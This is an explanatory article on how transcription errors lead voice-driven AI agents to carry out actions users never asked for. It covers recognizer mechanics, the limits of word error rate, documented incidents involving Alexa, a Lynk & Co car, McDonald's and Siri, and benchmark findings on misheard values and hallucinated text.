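# How transcription errors lead voice-driven AI agents to take unintended actions

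## How a spoken command becomes an action

A voice agent is a computer program that people operate by talking to it and that can act for them, for example by booking appointments, sending messages, placing orders, editing customer records, or switching devices on and off. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), defines a voice agent more broadly as a system that receives speech, keeps track of the conversation or task, selects a response or action, and produces speech "or another observable consequence". People typically use voice agents in phone support, cars, smart homes and wearables, where their hands or eyes are busy.

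Most voice-driven agents turn speech into text before doing anything else with it. A transcription error is a difference between that text and what the person said. Someone reading dictation or captions can often spot a wrong word and ignore it, but a voice agent passes the text to another program, which acts on it.

### One request, step by step

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an assistant to "send a package to fifteen Oak Street".

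Most voice agents handle a spoken command with a chain of separate programs called a cascade, according to *MTVA-Bench* (2026), which tests the language models in such chains. A speech recognizer turns the audio into a transcript, a step called automatic speech recognition (ASR). A language model takes the transcript and produces a reply and any calls to outside software. A speech synthesizer then turns the reply into audio.

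A spoken command first reaches the agent through a microphone. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a Salesforce tutorial by Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a cascade in which the program samples the sound 16,000 times per second and sends the samples onward in 20-millisecond slices. An average word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), so it fills about a dozen slices.

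An agent on a phone line can start listening when the call connects. A smart speaker in a kitchen also picks up talk that isn't meant for it, so it waits for a wake word such as "Hey Siri". Apple describes Siri's wake-word system, as of iOS 17, as a series of filters. A small detector runs all the time and discards audio without the phrase. A larger model rechecks whatever gets through, and on personal devices another model compares the voice with the owner's. A final check uses the whole utterance to estimate whether the person was talking to the device. Apple gives "seriously" and "cereal" as examples of words that can trigger the system by mistake.

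Next the program has to decide that the speaker has finished, a step known as endpointing. The simple method is to wait for a set period of silence, which is 700 milliseconds in Qiu and colleagues' agent and 500 in the sample settings of OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* guide. OpenAI also offers a classifier that estimates from the words whether the sentence is complete and waits longer if it trails off. A program that decides too early can miss a correction. Ivry and colleagues imagine someone who says "fifty–sorry, fifteen" to an agent that places the order before it receives the second number.

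The recognizer turns sound into words. Jurafsky and Martin explain that recognizers in the family that includes OpenAI's Whisper condense the audio into a shorter series of numerical summaries, then write the text piece by piece. At each step, the recognizer estimates which piece is most probable, given the audio and the text so far. Recognizers built for live conversation also produce partial transcripts that change while the person is still talking. Qiu and colleagues' agent ignores these and passes on only the final transcript. If the recognizer has made no errors, that transcript reads "send a package to fifteen Oak Street".

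The language model receives this line of text along with the conversation so far and a list of tools it may use. (Qiu and colleagues' demonstration is a hospital receptionist with five tools, including one that schedules appointments and one that cancels them.) For the parcel, the model might produce something like this:

`create_delivery(street_number=15, street="Oak Street")`

The model makes a tool call, which consists of the name of a function and its arguments, the values the function needs. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model, which either makes another call or composes a reply.

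The process ends with an order for 15 Oak Street in a delivery company's database. Xu and colleagues argue that these last steps should be kept separate, because choosing a tool is different from running it, and a tool can run without changing the record as intended. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide likewise advises developers testing a booking assistant to listen to the spoken confirmation and also check the appointment that the system saved.

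### The same path with "fifty"

Suppose that noise covers the end of the number and the recognizer writes "send a package to fifty Oak Street". The transcript is good English, and the language model picks the right tool and copies the number accurately into the right argument. The function runs. If there is a house at number 50, the database accepts the order and the agent announces that the package is on its way. The package goes to the wrong house even though every step after the recognizer worked correctly.

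No error message appears, because the later steps have only the transcript to go by. With some other values, the mistake would have been caught. *BFCL Audio*, a test of spoken tool use that Salesforce built with Berkeley researchers, describes a caller who reads out an Employer Identification Number and a recognizer that gets one digit wrong. The receiving system rejects the invalid number and the call fails, which is annoying but leaves nothing to reverse. A system would usually accept a wrong street number, because most wrong ones are also real addresses.

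### Word error rate

Researchers usually score recognizers by word error rate (WER). They line the transcript up against a correct one and count the smallest number of word changes that would turn one into the other. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. Then:

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words actually spoken

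Jurafsky and Martin calculate the word error rate for a line from a recorded phone call. The speaker used 13 words, and the recognizer made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the rate is 100 × 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate for a very poor transcript can exceed 100%.

Counted the same way, the parcel request "send the package to fifteen Oak Street" is seven words long.

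| Transcript | Errors | WER | Where the parcel goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| send the package to fifteen Oak Street | none | 0% | 15 Oak Street |
| send **a** package to fifteen Oak Street | 1 substitution | 14.3% | 15 Oak Street |
| send the package to **fifty** Oak Street | 1 substitution | 14.3% | 50 Oak Street |
| send package to fifteen Oak | 2 deletions | 28.6% | probably 15 Oak Street |

Word error rate (WER) treats every type of error as equally important, as *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out. Transcribing "the" as "a" therefore counts as much as transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty", and a delivery request with a poor WER may still send the parcel to the right address. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) makes the same comparison with a thermostat command, in which "the" becomes "a" or "22" becomes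 "32". In its tests, errors in numbers spoiled far more tool calls than errors in words like "the".

Scorers commonly convert numbers to one written form before counting errors, because otherwise a recognizer that writes "15" for "fifteen" would be penalized for a usable transcript. Jurafsky and Martin report broad agreement that a better measure would give more weight to words like "Tuesday" than to words like "of", but researchers have struggled to agree on one that works for every application.

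### Cascades and speech-native models

A speech-native model takes in audio directly and can issue a tool call without a separate transcript. OpenAI offers both designs. Its Realtime API uses one model to interpret the audio, decide what to do and answer in speech, while its "chained" pipeline is a cascade. A newer product, GPT-Live, falls between the two. One model listens and speaks at the same time, and hands reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. If that backend is an existing text system, it has only what the live model passes to it, much as the language model in a cascade has only the transcript.

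The boundary is also unclear inside the models. Qiu and colleagues distinguish the few models that process speech end to end, such as Moshi, from a much larger group in which developers have trained a text model together with components for speech input and output. The larger group still reasons in text.

A cascade lets developers read the intermediate text, run checks on it and replace one component at a time, and Xu and colleagues note that this makes errors easier to locate. But the language model in a cascade never receives the audio. A speech-native model does, so it can sometimes recover a word that a recognizer would have got wrong. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript read "I had otoo accident" while the model answered, correctly, about an auto accident.

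The built-in transcript of a speech-native session can mislead anyone investigating a wrong action, because it comes from a separate recognizer running alongside the model. OpenAI warns in its API reference that this text may diverge from the model's interpretation and calls it "a rough guide". If the log shows "fifteen", the model may still have acted on a different number.

A speech-native model works without a transcript, but it can still mishear "fifteen" as "fifty", and the first visible trace of the mistake may be the tool call. In Salesforce's tests, speech-native models lost more accuracy than cascades did when requests moved from text to audio, though the models Salesforce names, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, are old.

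### What a single transcript leaves out

A speech recognizer usually scores several candidate sentences and can keep the most probable ones in a ranked list, called an n-best list. A cascade usually passes only the top candidate to the language model. If the recognizer gave "fifty" a probability of 51% and "fifteen" 48%, the language model would receive only "fifty", with no indication that "fifteen" was almost as likely.

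Developers try to make up for this with instructions to the language model. The sample prompt in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, tells the model that the caller's words may contain transcription errors and that it should ask the caller to repeat anything that doesn't make sense. This is reasonable advice for garbled text, but a wrong address like "fifty Oak Street" still makes sense. Salesforce's prompt is stricter and tells the model not to trust important details blindly. But the model isn't told which details were uncertain, so it has little basis for doubting one street number more than another.

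One check in Apple's wake-word system uses the alternatives that a single transcript discards to judge whether someone was addressing Siri. It examines a lattice, a graph of the top few competing word sequences. Clear requests tend to leave few competitors or none, whereas background noise and similar-sounding speech can leave many. Apple doesn't rely on the single best transcript for this check because the recognizer sometimes "hallucinates" the wake phrase.

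A plain transcript can also omit who spoke. Ivry and colleagues point out that if someone in the next room calls out "fifty", the agent can use that number instead of the user's "fifteen", even when it has recognized both words correctly. A plain transcript also leaves out tone of voice. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested pairs of recordings in which the same words, delivered differently, called for different actions. A cascade took the right action on both recordings in 5% of scenarios, and the best system tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did so in 35%.

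Access to the audio helps, but a model can still fail to use the information in it. *Still Between Us?* (2026) records an exchange with GPT-4o's audio preview, an older speech-native model. A user starts a question about baseball, and a second person interrupts to say they want to double-check something. The model tells them to go ahead, as if the user had said it.

### What counts as an unintended action

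An unintended action is a change outside the conversation (an order, a message, an edited record, a device switched on) that the user did not ask for and that the agent made because it got the user's words wrong. Actions are always judged against the original request. Wang and colleagues score agents the same way. They treat the altered transcript as a recognition error, not a revised request, so an agent that follows it perfectly has still done the wrong thing.

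An unintended action still counts if the agent later undoes it. In the scoring scheme that Ivry and colleagues propose, an agent that orders a delivery to the wrong address, cancels it and places the right order has reached the goal but still committed a violation. They also penalize an agent that guesses a missing number and happens to be right. Such a guess is reckless, but it falls outside the definition used here because the user gets what they asked for. The definition also excludes an agent's failure to act after mishearing a request.

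A reasoning error by the language model can produce the same wrong order as a transcription error. For example, the model might enter 50 when the transcript reads "fifteen", or use the customer's billing address by mistake. *MTVA-Bench* notes that tests of whole voice systems combine both kinds of error in a single score. Wang and colleagues separate them by rerunning each request with a correct transcript. If the tool call is still wrong, the recognizer did not cause the failure. Even with perfect transcripts, their main test agent chose the right action only 82.3% of the time.

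An agent can transcribe every word correctly and still take an action the user never wanted, because it responds to speech not meant for it, such as a remark to a friend, a line from the television or the bystander's "fifty". The error is in deciding whose speech to follow, which Xu and colleagues treat as a separate question from recognition. False wake-ups can involve both kinds of error. A device that mistakes "cereal" for "Siri" has misheard one word, and may then correctly transcribe a conversation that wasn't addressed to it.

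In a deliberate audio attack, the attacker shapes a sound so that the system registers a command of the attacker's choosing, and can keep trying different sounds until one works. Ordinary mishearing is accidental, as when a system transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" because the two words sound alike.

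## Documented cases of misheard commands being carried out

In 2018 an Amazon Echo smart speaker recorded a couple's private conversation at their home in Portland, Oregon, and sent it to one of their contacts, though neither of them had asked it to. US senators Jeff Flake and Chris Coons wrote to the company about the incident, and Amazon (2018) replied with an explanation of what Alexa, the Echo's voice assistant, had misheard. McDonald's and the Chinese carmaker Lynk & Co, whose voice systems also carried out the wrong requests, gave the press much shorter explanations.

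### A message nobody dictated

By Amazon's account, Alexa misheard the couple's conversation four times in a row.

| What Alexa mistook the conversation for | What Alexa did next |
|---|---|
| the wake word | started sending audio to Amazon's servers |
| a request to send a message | asked "To whom?" |
| a name in the contact list | repeated the name and asked "right?" |
| "right" | sent the recording |

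The false wake word got past both the detector in the speaker and a second, more powerful check on Amazon's servers. Amazon also says the service should stop processing speech that isn't intended for Alexa, but it evidently didn't in Portland.

Once something resembling "Alexa" had woken the Echo, nobody had to say it again. An Echo normally stops sending audio when a request ends, but it starts again if Alexa asks a follow-up question, such as how long to set a timer for. The Echo therefore sent more of the same conversation after each of Alexa's questions.

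The four mistakes were linked, which makes the sequence less of a coincidence than four independent accidents would be. The later ones could only happen because of the false wake-up. Alexa's questions probably made them more likely too, since the software was expecting first a name and then a yes. People also often say "right," which can mean yes, when they talk to each other.

Amazon told the senators that events like this one are "exceedingly rare" because Alexa confirms important actions, such as sending a message. According to Amazon, Alexa did ask for confirmation in Portland, but the couple were still talking, and the answer came through the same microphone and speech recognizer that had already produced three mistakes.

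The family's account is different. The woman, whom the press named only as Danielle, told the television station KIRO 7 that the device had not warned her aloud that it was about to send a recording. Both accounts could be true if the device's volume was low or she was some distance from it. DW reports that the couple had Amazon devices throughout their home. Amazon's files might not settle the matter. Amazon (2019) told Coons in a later letter that it keeps customers' recordings and transcripts until customers delete them, but doesn't store the audio of Alexa's replies.

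The couple unplugged their devices, and Amazon told KIRO 7 that it was taking steps to prevent a repeat. In its letter to the senators that July, Amazon described continuing work to improve wake-word accuracy and reduce false responses, but no change to how Alexa confirms a message.

### Alexa's laugh

Earlier in 2018, Echo owners began reporting that their speakers were laughing at random. NPR (2018) quotes a Reddit user who said Alexa "did an evil laugh" after the third request to turn off lights that kept coming back on. Amazon explained that Alexa could, in rare circumstances, mistakenly hear the command "Alexa, laugh".

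Alexa's laughter changed nothing outside the conversation, so it doesn't meet the earlier definition of an unintended action, but the device was still carrying out a misheard command. Amazon deployed a fix the day it confirmed the problem, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Says It Has Fixed Randomly Laughing Alexa Speakers* (2018), and was unusually specific about what it changed. The company disabled the short command and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which is less likely to be confused with other speech. It also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing. The spoken reply doesn't prevent a mistake, but it lets someone who asked about the lights know what went wrong.

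Neither change required a better recognizer. Amazon could make the command longer because people rarely need a speaker to laugh quickly, but a longer command would annoy people if they had to use it every evening to turn off the lights.

### Headlights switched off on a highway

On the night of February 25, 2026, someone in a moving Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, asked the car to turn off the reading light. The headlights went out and the car hit a highway guardrail.

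Lynk & Co executive Mu Jun confirmed that a voice command had mistakenly switched off the headlights of a moving Z20, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*. Ismail (2026) points out in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* that the evidence is better than usual for a story of this kind. Dashcam footage shows the crash, and the people in the car seem to be talking normally just afterwards. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* treats the link between the headlights and the crash as an allegation.

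It is much less clear whether the car misheard anything. The recognizer might have dropped the word "reading" and passed on a request to turn off the lights, or it might have produced an accurate transcript and the assistant then switched off the wrong lights. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reports that the voice recognition system "misinterpreted" the command, which could mean either. In Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), Zhang Xiang of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association called it a problem of voice recognition and control logic, which could also describe either failure.

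Some details suggest a fault in the control logic rather than a transcription error. Caixin reports that the headlights went out instead of the reading light, but Global Times reports that both went out, and the company apologized for an issue with the "linkage" of the lighting system. A control fault would explain why the lights went off together, although a transcript missing the word "reading" could have the same effect.

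After the crash, owners of other electric cars tested their own vehicles. Ismail, citing the website CnEVPost, reports that the cars mostly refused a direct command to switch off the headlights, but some models obeyed a vague command about all the lights. A block that covers only direct requests about headlights would therefore give little protection against mishearing, because if the recognizer misses the word that identifies which light the person meant, the result is the kind of vague command that some cars obeyed.

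Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) explains how a voice assistant can turn off a car's headlights. In older cars, the driver turns a switch that closes a circuit. In many newer ones, central computers operate the headlights, windows and air conditioning, so a voice command can in principle control any of them unless the engineers block it. Some manufacturers' software checks the car's speed and whether it is dark before carrying out a command, then rejects dangerous commands or asks the driver to confirm them. Owners of other models from the Z20's brand found that their cars would not turn off the lights while in Drive. The Z20 either had no such check or had one that failed to block this command.

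Attempts to restore the headlights before the crash failed, according to Global Times. Owners told Gasgoo that they had long known about the flaw and worked around it by pulling and holding the high-beam lever. They then had to restart the system to return the lights to normal. A driver who didn't know this workaround was unlikely to discover it in the dark at highway speed.

Lynk & Co sent out a software update by the next day. While the car is moving, drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand. This works whether the original fault was in the recognizer or the assistant, because neither can any longer turn off the headlights on the road. In the statement, Mu didn't explain why the car chose the wrong lights, so the same confusion might still affect other functions. Some owners told Global Times that the quick response reassured them, while others thought such a basic safety flaw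 should never have existed. The industry experts in Caixin's report want carmakers to keep physical controls for anything that affects safety.

### Wrong orders at McDonald's

McDonald's and IBM launched their automated drive-through ordering system in 2021 and tested it at more than 100 restaurants, according to CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders*. Customers posted videos of the results.

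Fortune (2023) describes a video of a woman who tries several times to buy a cup of ice cream. The system asks which toppings she wants, and she answers, "None, nothing, nada!" A caramel sundae appears on her order. Another customer, Ren Adams, wanted a hash brown, a sweet tea and a Coke, but her screenshot shows nine large sweet teas, a large Diet Coke and hash browns.

Customers could see mistakes on the order screen before they paid, but to correct them they had to speak to the same system again. The woman who wanted ice cream could see that her order was wrong, but repeating herself didn't help. Her companion suggested ordering inside, and they eventually drove away.

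It is hard to tell from a picture of the order what went wrong, and each possible fault would need a different fix. The system may have misheard "none", or understood her and matched a plain cup of ice cream to the wrong menu item. The nine teas could have come from a misheard number, software that added the same item repeatedly, or another customer's voice.

McDonald's ended the test in June 2024 and planned to remove the equipment by the end of July, according to *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* (Morris, 2024). *Bacon ice cream and nugget overload sees misfiring McDonald's AI withdrawn* (Gerken, 2024) connects the decision with the videos, but the McDonald's statement that Morris quotes does not. It refers to "successes to date" and an opportunity to explore voice ordering more broadly. The company told CBS News that it had wanted to find out whether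 the technology could make work simpler for staff and service faster for customers. Neither statement identifies a fault or a repair, and a restaurant chain might also drop a system because it is slow or expensive, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about how often the system misheard people.

### Words heard correctly but not meant for the device

About 15 police officers arrived at a Sydney gym after boxing trainer Jamie Alleyne's Apple Watch called the emergency services during a training session (Hetzner, 2023). Alleyne's boxing mitts seem to have pressed the button that activates Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The trainer then shouted a combination of punches, "1-1-2", and 112 is an emergency number in Australia. The operator heard loud thumps, followed by "Good shot." The headline, *Police raided a gym after Apple’s Siri misheard a personal trainer’s words*, attributes the call to mishearing,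 but the article describes an accidental activation.

Siri apparently recognized all three digits correctly. The error was treating an instruction to a client as a command to the watch, so perfect speech recognition would not have prevented the call.

Siri already had a safeguard for emergency calls on iPhones nearly six years earlier. Fortune (2017) describes a spoken warning, "Calling Emergency Services in five seconds", after which the call goes ahead unless the user cancels. The article covers a prank in which people persuaded their friends to say "Hey Siri, 108". There too, the phone heard the words correctly, but the speaker didn't know the words would trigger an emergency call. Hetzner doesn't say whether the watch gave a warning in the gym. If it did, a trainer wearing padded mitts in the middle of a drill could easily have missed it.

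In Portland, Alexa was supposed to send the message only after someone said yes, whereas Siri places the call if the user does nothing during its countdown. Alexa would not have sent the message if the couple had been silent, but they were in the middle of a conversation.

Hetzner reports no change by Apple. Alleyne planned to advise the gym's staff to take their watches off while training.

Television can cause the same problem. In *iOS 26 mistakenly calls 911 during streaming services* (2025), a post on Apple's support forum, a user complains that an iPad tried to call 911 because an actor in a show had said to. The iPad also tried to search for a CEO after a character said the company needed a new one. This single account isn't strong enough to count as a confirmed incident. If it is accurate, the recognizer again worked correctly, and the device should have ignored the show's dialogue.

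The Portland case involved both kinds of error, because the couple weren't talking to Alexa and Alexa misheard them. Better recognition might have stopped the message at any of the four steps, but it wouldn't have helped in the gym case.

### What incident reports leave out

An investigator needs both the audio and the transcript to tell whether a voice assistant misheard a command or misinterpreted it. Both often exist for Alexa, and Amazon's Voice History feature lets customers play the audio their device sent, read the transcript and see how Alexa responded. But the recordings are in private accounts, and customers can delete them. The reports on the Lynk & Co crash include the spoken command but not the car's transcript of it, so they don't establish which kind of error occurred.

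Company figures are also hard to use. Flake and Coons asked Amazon how many complaints it had received about Echo devices misinterpreting commands of any kind. Amazon answered more narrowly, saying it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. It also said that customers talk to Alexa billions of times per month, but not how many messages Alexa sends, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the complaints.

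Complaints also undercount errors, because a customer has to notice the mistake, realize that the assistant caused it and report it. Even if Alexa got only one request in a million wrong, it would make a thousand mistakes for every billion requests, and Amazon might hear about very few of them.

Restaurants' published accuracy figures can be just as hard to interpret. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* mentions that Popeyes in the UK reported 97% accuracy in a pilot of its own system, but doesn't specify what Popeyes counted. If 97% of orders were right, about one customer in 33 got a wrong order. If the figure refers to individual words, the share of wrong orders could be considerably higher, because an order contains many words and a single wrong number can make the whole order wrong.

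Two of the systems are also old. Alexa in 2018 had the same basic design as a modern cascade, with a recognizer followed by software that interpreted the text, but both parts have changed a great deal since then. The McDonald's test ended in 2024. These failures show how a mistake can lead to an action, and newer agents could still fail in the same ways, but the cases don't show how often today's agents do.

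The most serious gap in the documented cases is probably ordinary mistakes. In its letter to the senators, Amazon gave the example of Alexa setting a timer for 13 minutes instead of 30 in a busy kitchen. It said customers normally hear the error in Alexa's reply and can repeat the request, but the noise that hid the number may also hide the reply. When the timer goes off 17 minutes early, the cook assumes they misspoke or just sets it again, and nobody reports the error. Similarly, an order with one extra sweet tea probably doesn't make as good a video as an order with nine, and the customer may not notice the mistake until they get home.

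## How speech recognizers produce wrong words

Most evidence about transcription errors comes from tests that run recordings of known sentences through several recognizers, because incident reports seldom include a recording or transcript.

A recognizer has two things to go on: how well a piece of text fits the sound, and how common that text is in the language. Older recognizers calculated the two separately and multiplied them (∝ means "is proportional to"):

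P(text | audio) ∝ P(audio | text) × P(text)

Researchers call the last term the language prior. Current recognizers learn both parts together, but the formula is still a good guide to their mistakes. A clear sound usually determines which word the recognizer writes. If the sound is faint or ambiguous, the prior has more influence, and the recognizer tends to write what people usually say.

### Words that sound alike

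Recognizers can confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", especially when the stress shifts. English speakers usually stress the second syllable of "fifteen" and the first of "fifty", but they often stress the first syllable of "fifteen" when another stressed word follows, as in "fifteen Oak Street". The final n may then be the only clear difference, and noise easily covers it. "Can" and "can't" cause similar trouble because many Americans barely pronounce the final t. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, give the example of "no I can" turning into "no I can't". The recognizer's prior can't do much to separate either pair, since both versions are ordinary English.

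Street names are a good way to measure this kind of error. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, recorded 78 people in the United States saying "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. On average, 15 speech models got the name wrong 44% of the time, for example by writing "Bont" for "Font". Together AI's post about the same research, *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), gives 39%. The 15 models include some very small ones, but even the largest version of Whisper got 27% of the names wrong.

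Some of these names are rare, so the models may not have learned them. Zhou and colleagues tested this by listing all 29 names in the prompt for the models that accept one. Average accuracy was still only 76%, which suggests that much of the difficulty is telling the sounds apart.

Recognizers get more words wrong when the acoustics are poor. Tay and colleagues built WildASR, a benchmark that distorts real recordings in controlled ways, and tested seven recognizers on it. In conversational English, the average word error rate rose from 19.9% to 31.9% with echo and to 30.6% with clipping, which occurs when a sound is too loud for the microphone. People who listened to WildASR recordings had an error rate of only 4.7%, so the words were mostly still audible.

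The recognizers in that test are no longer the newest, but background talk still causes serious problems for current ones. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues tested eleven systems in October and November 2026 for *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026). With a distant microphone and several people talking in the background, error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%. Most of the errors were missing words.

### Rare names and codes

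Context often helps a speech recognizer identify an unclear word in an ordinary sentence. It helps much less after "my surname is", because almost any name could follow, and it doesn't help with a random code, because each character is independent of the one before.

In *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026), 85 people read out workplace messages containing 1,482 exact values, such as dates and email addresses, and 19 recognizer setups transcribed the speech. The best setup recovered 91.8% of the values. Amounts, dates and other numerical values were fairly easy, with 93.7% recovered across all the systems, but the median system recovered only 63.1% of email addresses, 55.0% of postal addresses and 46.8% of web addresses. A phone agent would probably recover fewer, because the readers in the study dictated carefully and named the symbols aloud. *τ-Elicitation* (2026), which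 tests whole conversations, also found medication names much harder than phone numbers.

The prior can also cause a recognizer to replace an unusual word that the speaker pronounced clearly. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) describes recognizers turning the programming term "async" into "a sink". Suppose "async" fits the sound ten times better, but "a sink" is a hundred times more common in the training data. By the formula above, "a sink" will score ten times higher than "async", and the recognizer will choose it.

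*Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) found the same effect in Dutch. When a reader said the nonword "zoort", the recognizer wrote "soort" ("kind"). In another recording, the sound cut out partway through "blazen" ("to blow"), and the recognizer supplied the whole word. The study lists only a handful of such cases, so it is stronger evidence that the effect occurs than of how often it occurs.

### Numbers and symbols in the wrong form

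A recognizer can identify every word correctly and still write a value in a form that software can't use. Converting "seven" to "7" is a separate step, called inverse text normalization, and systems differ widely in how they do it. Mansoor and colleagues' English scripts contained 276 numbers written in digits. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR wrote 68% of them as words, and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe wrote 45% as words. This probably does little harm in a voice agent, because a language model can usually interpret "seven" as 7. "Three twenty-five" is harder to interpret because it could be a price, a time or a room number.

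Lost symbols are more dangerous. In one of Baumgartner and colleagues' examples, the speaker says "double dash dry dash run", which should become `--dry-run`. Programmers commonly use this setting to test an operation without carrying it out. If the transcript contains only "dry run" and the agent leaves the setting out of its command, it may carry out the operation.

Speech recognizers can also write in the wrong script. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are very similar, but they are written in different scripts. Even with Urdu selected, Qwen3-ASR transcribed 17 of Mansoor and colleagues' 20 Urdu clips mostly in the Hindi script. If a customer's name were transcribed that way, an agent would find no match for it among names in Urdu script.

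### Why a low word error rate can hide wrong values

The recognizer with the lowest word error rate in Baumgartner and colleagues' test came twelfth at recovering exact values.

| System | Word error rate | Values recovered | Recordings with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro (whole files) | 4.3% | 84.5% | 50.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.8% | 87.6% | 54.3% |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe | 5.9% | 91.8% | 68.7% |
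| Deepgram Nova-3 (whole files) | 8.2% | 90.9% | 68.7% |

A recognizer can have a low word error rate and still get exact values wrong, such as names and web addresses, because they make up a small share of what people say. In Mansoor and colleagues' English recordings, only 183 of 10,776 words belong to names. A recognizer that got only those words wrong would have a word error rate of 1.7%, which is excellent. Word error rate also usually ignores punctuation, so a recognizer can drop the dots in a web address without increasing its error rate.

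Small error rates also add up when a request contains several values. The recordings in *VoiceCodeBench* contain about five values each. If a system gets each value right 91.8% of the time and errors are independent, it will get all five right in about 65% of recordings (0.918⁵). The measured figure is higher, at 68.7%, probably because errors cluster in difficult recordings. Almost a third of the transcripts therefore contain at least one wrong value.

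Word error rate poorly predicts how many values a system recovers, though how poorly depends on the scoring method. Baumgartner and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.28 between the two, where −1 would mean that systems with fewer word errors always recovered more values. An earlier version of their paper, which covered 12 systems and counted word errors differently, reported −0.73.

### Words nobody said

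*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested the speech recognizer Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from recordings made for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused longer.

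Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains why Whisper can write words nobody said during a pause. Whisper writes text with a language model guided by the audio. When there is little audio to guide it, the model relies on what it learned in training about which words are likely. Whisper also has no symbol for silence, so it has to stop writing when nobody is speaking, which it does badly. When Mansoor and colleagues tested Whisper on silent clips, one version mostly wrote "you" or "Thank you for watching."

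Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on clips without speech. The model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. Published rates vary widely with the clips and with what researchers count. When Zolkepli also counted stray full stops, the rate rose to 100%. A 2025 study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found that the same model produced some output for 40.3% of recordings without speech.

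These figures are for the model alone, and many products put a speech detector in front of it. OpenAI's current streaming version of Whisper produced no text for Mansoor and colleagues' ten silent clips.

Other designs seem much less prone to invention. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two recognizers that process sound in short slices and can output a "blank" when a slice adds no text. They transcribed about 10,000 WildASR recordings, most of them distorted. An automatic filter flagged some of the transcripts, and a language model that judged these confirmed one fluent invention by the first recognizer and eight by the second. Allowing for cases that the filter missed, the second recognizer's total was probably a few dozen. Sayed and colleagues write that these designs dominate commercial speech recognition, while Zolkepli says Whisper is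 still what runs in production. Zolkepli relies on download counts, which don't cover recognizers that companies offer only as online services.

Recognizers can also invent words during real speech. When Tay and colleagues added split-second bursts of noise to conversations, the average character error rate in Japanese rose from 19.7% to 138.7%, so the transcripts must contain many extra characters.

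Very short and cut-off recordings are also risky. Tay and colleagues warn that "delete" and "delete all" are very different instructions, and a recognizer may complete a phrase that the speaker never finished. They used a language model to check the transcripts for serious errors of meaning. Depending on the recognizer, it flagged 6% to 12% of cut-off English recordings and 21% to 39% of English utterances under six words. These figures probably include ordinary mishearings as well as invented text. Still, voice agents often depend on very short replies, and Sayed and colleagues found a case in which "no" was transcribed as "you know".

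### Fluent errors and garbled ones

One of Sayed and colleagues' recognizers transcribed a remark about birds that "still look like a dinosaur" as one about things that "look like a diamond sword". When the researchers disabled the last stage of the other recognizer, it produced "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter". The second transcript is obviously broken, but the first is grammatical, though odd, and "fifty Oak Street" looks normal.

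A recognizer's language prior steers it away from strings that nobody would say. This prevents many errors, but it also makes the remaining ones look like things people do say. Missing words can be just as hard to spot, because a transcript has no gap where they should be.

Word error rate doesn't distinguish fluent invented text from nonsense, so both can get the same score. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues point out in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* that this metric often fails to reveal invented text.

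### Missing endings and quiet speech

If someone says "turn off the heating at ten" and the recognizer drops the last two words, the transcript is still a complete command, but the agent will turn off the heating now. An endpointing mistake or a speech detector that treats a quiet voice as silence can cause this.

Mansoor and colleagues tried to separate these causes with 16 whispered messages. Two AssemblyAI models dropped the last three or more words from four of the messages. Turning off end-of-turn detection hardly helped. The newer model still left out 22.7% of all whispered words, down from 25.7%. With Zoom's recognizer, waiting five seconds instead of 600 milliseconds before ending a segment reduced missing words from 27.6% to 21.2%. Making the speech detector less strict in the researchers' own installation of Qwen3-ASR helped far more, reducing missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%.

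All those messages came from one speaker, so Mansoor and colleagues repeated the test with recordings of 107 people whispering a well-known passage. The same four systems lost between 7% and 31% of the words. Several others, including Google's Gemini and GPT-Live-Transcribe, did almost as well with whispers as with normal speech.

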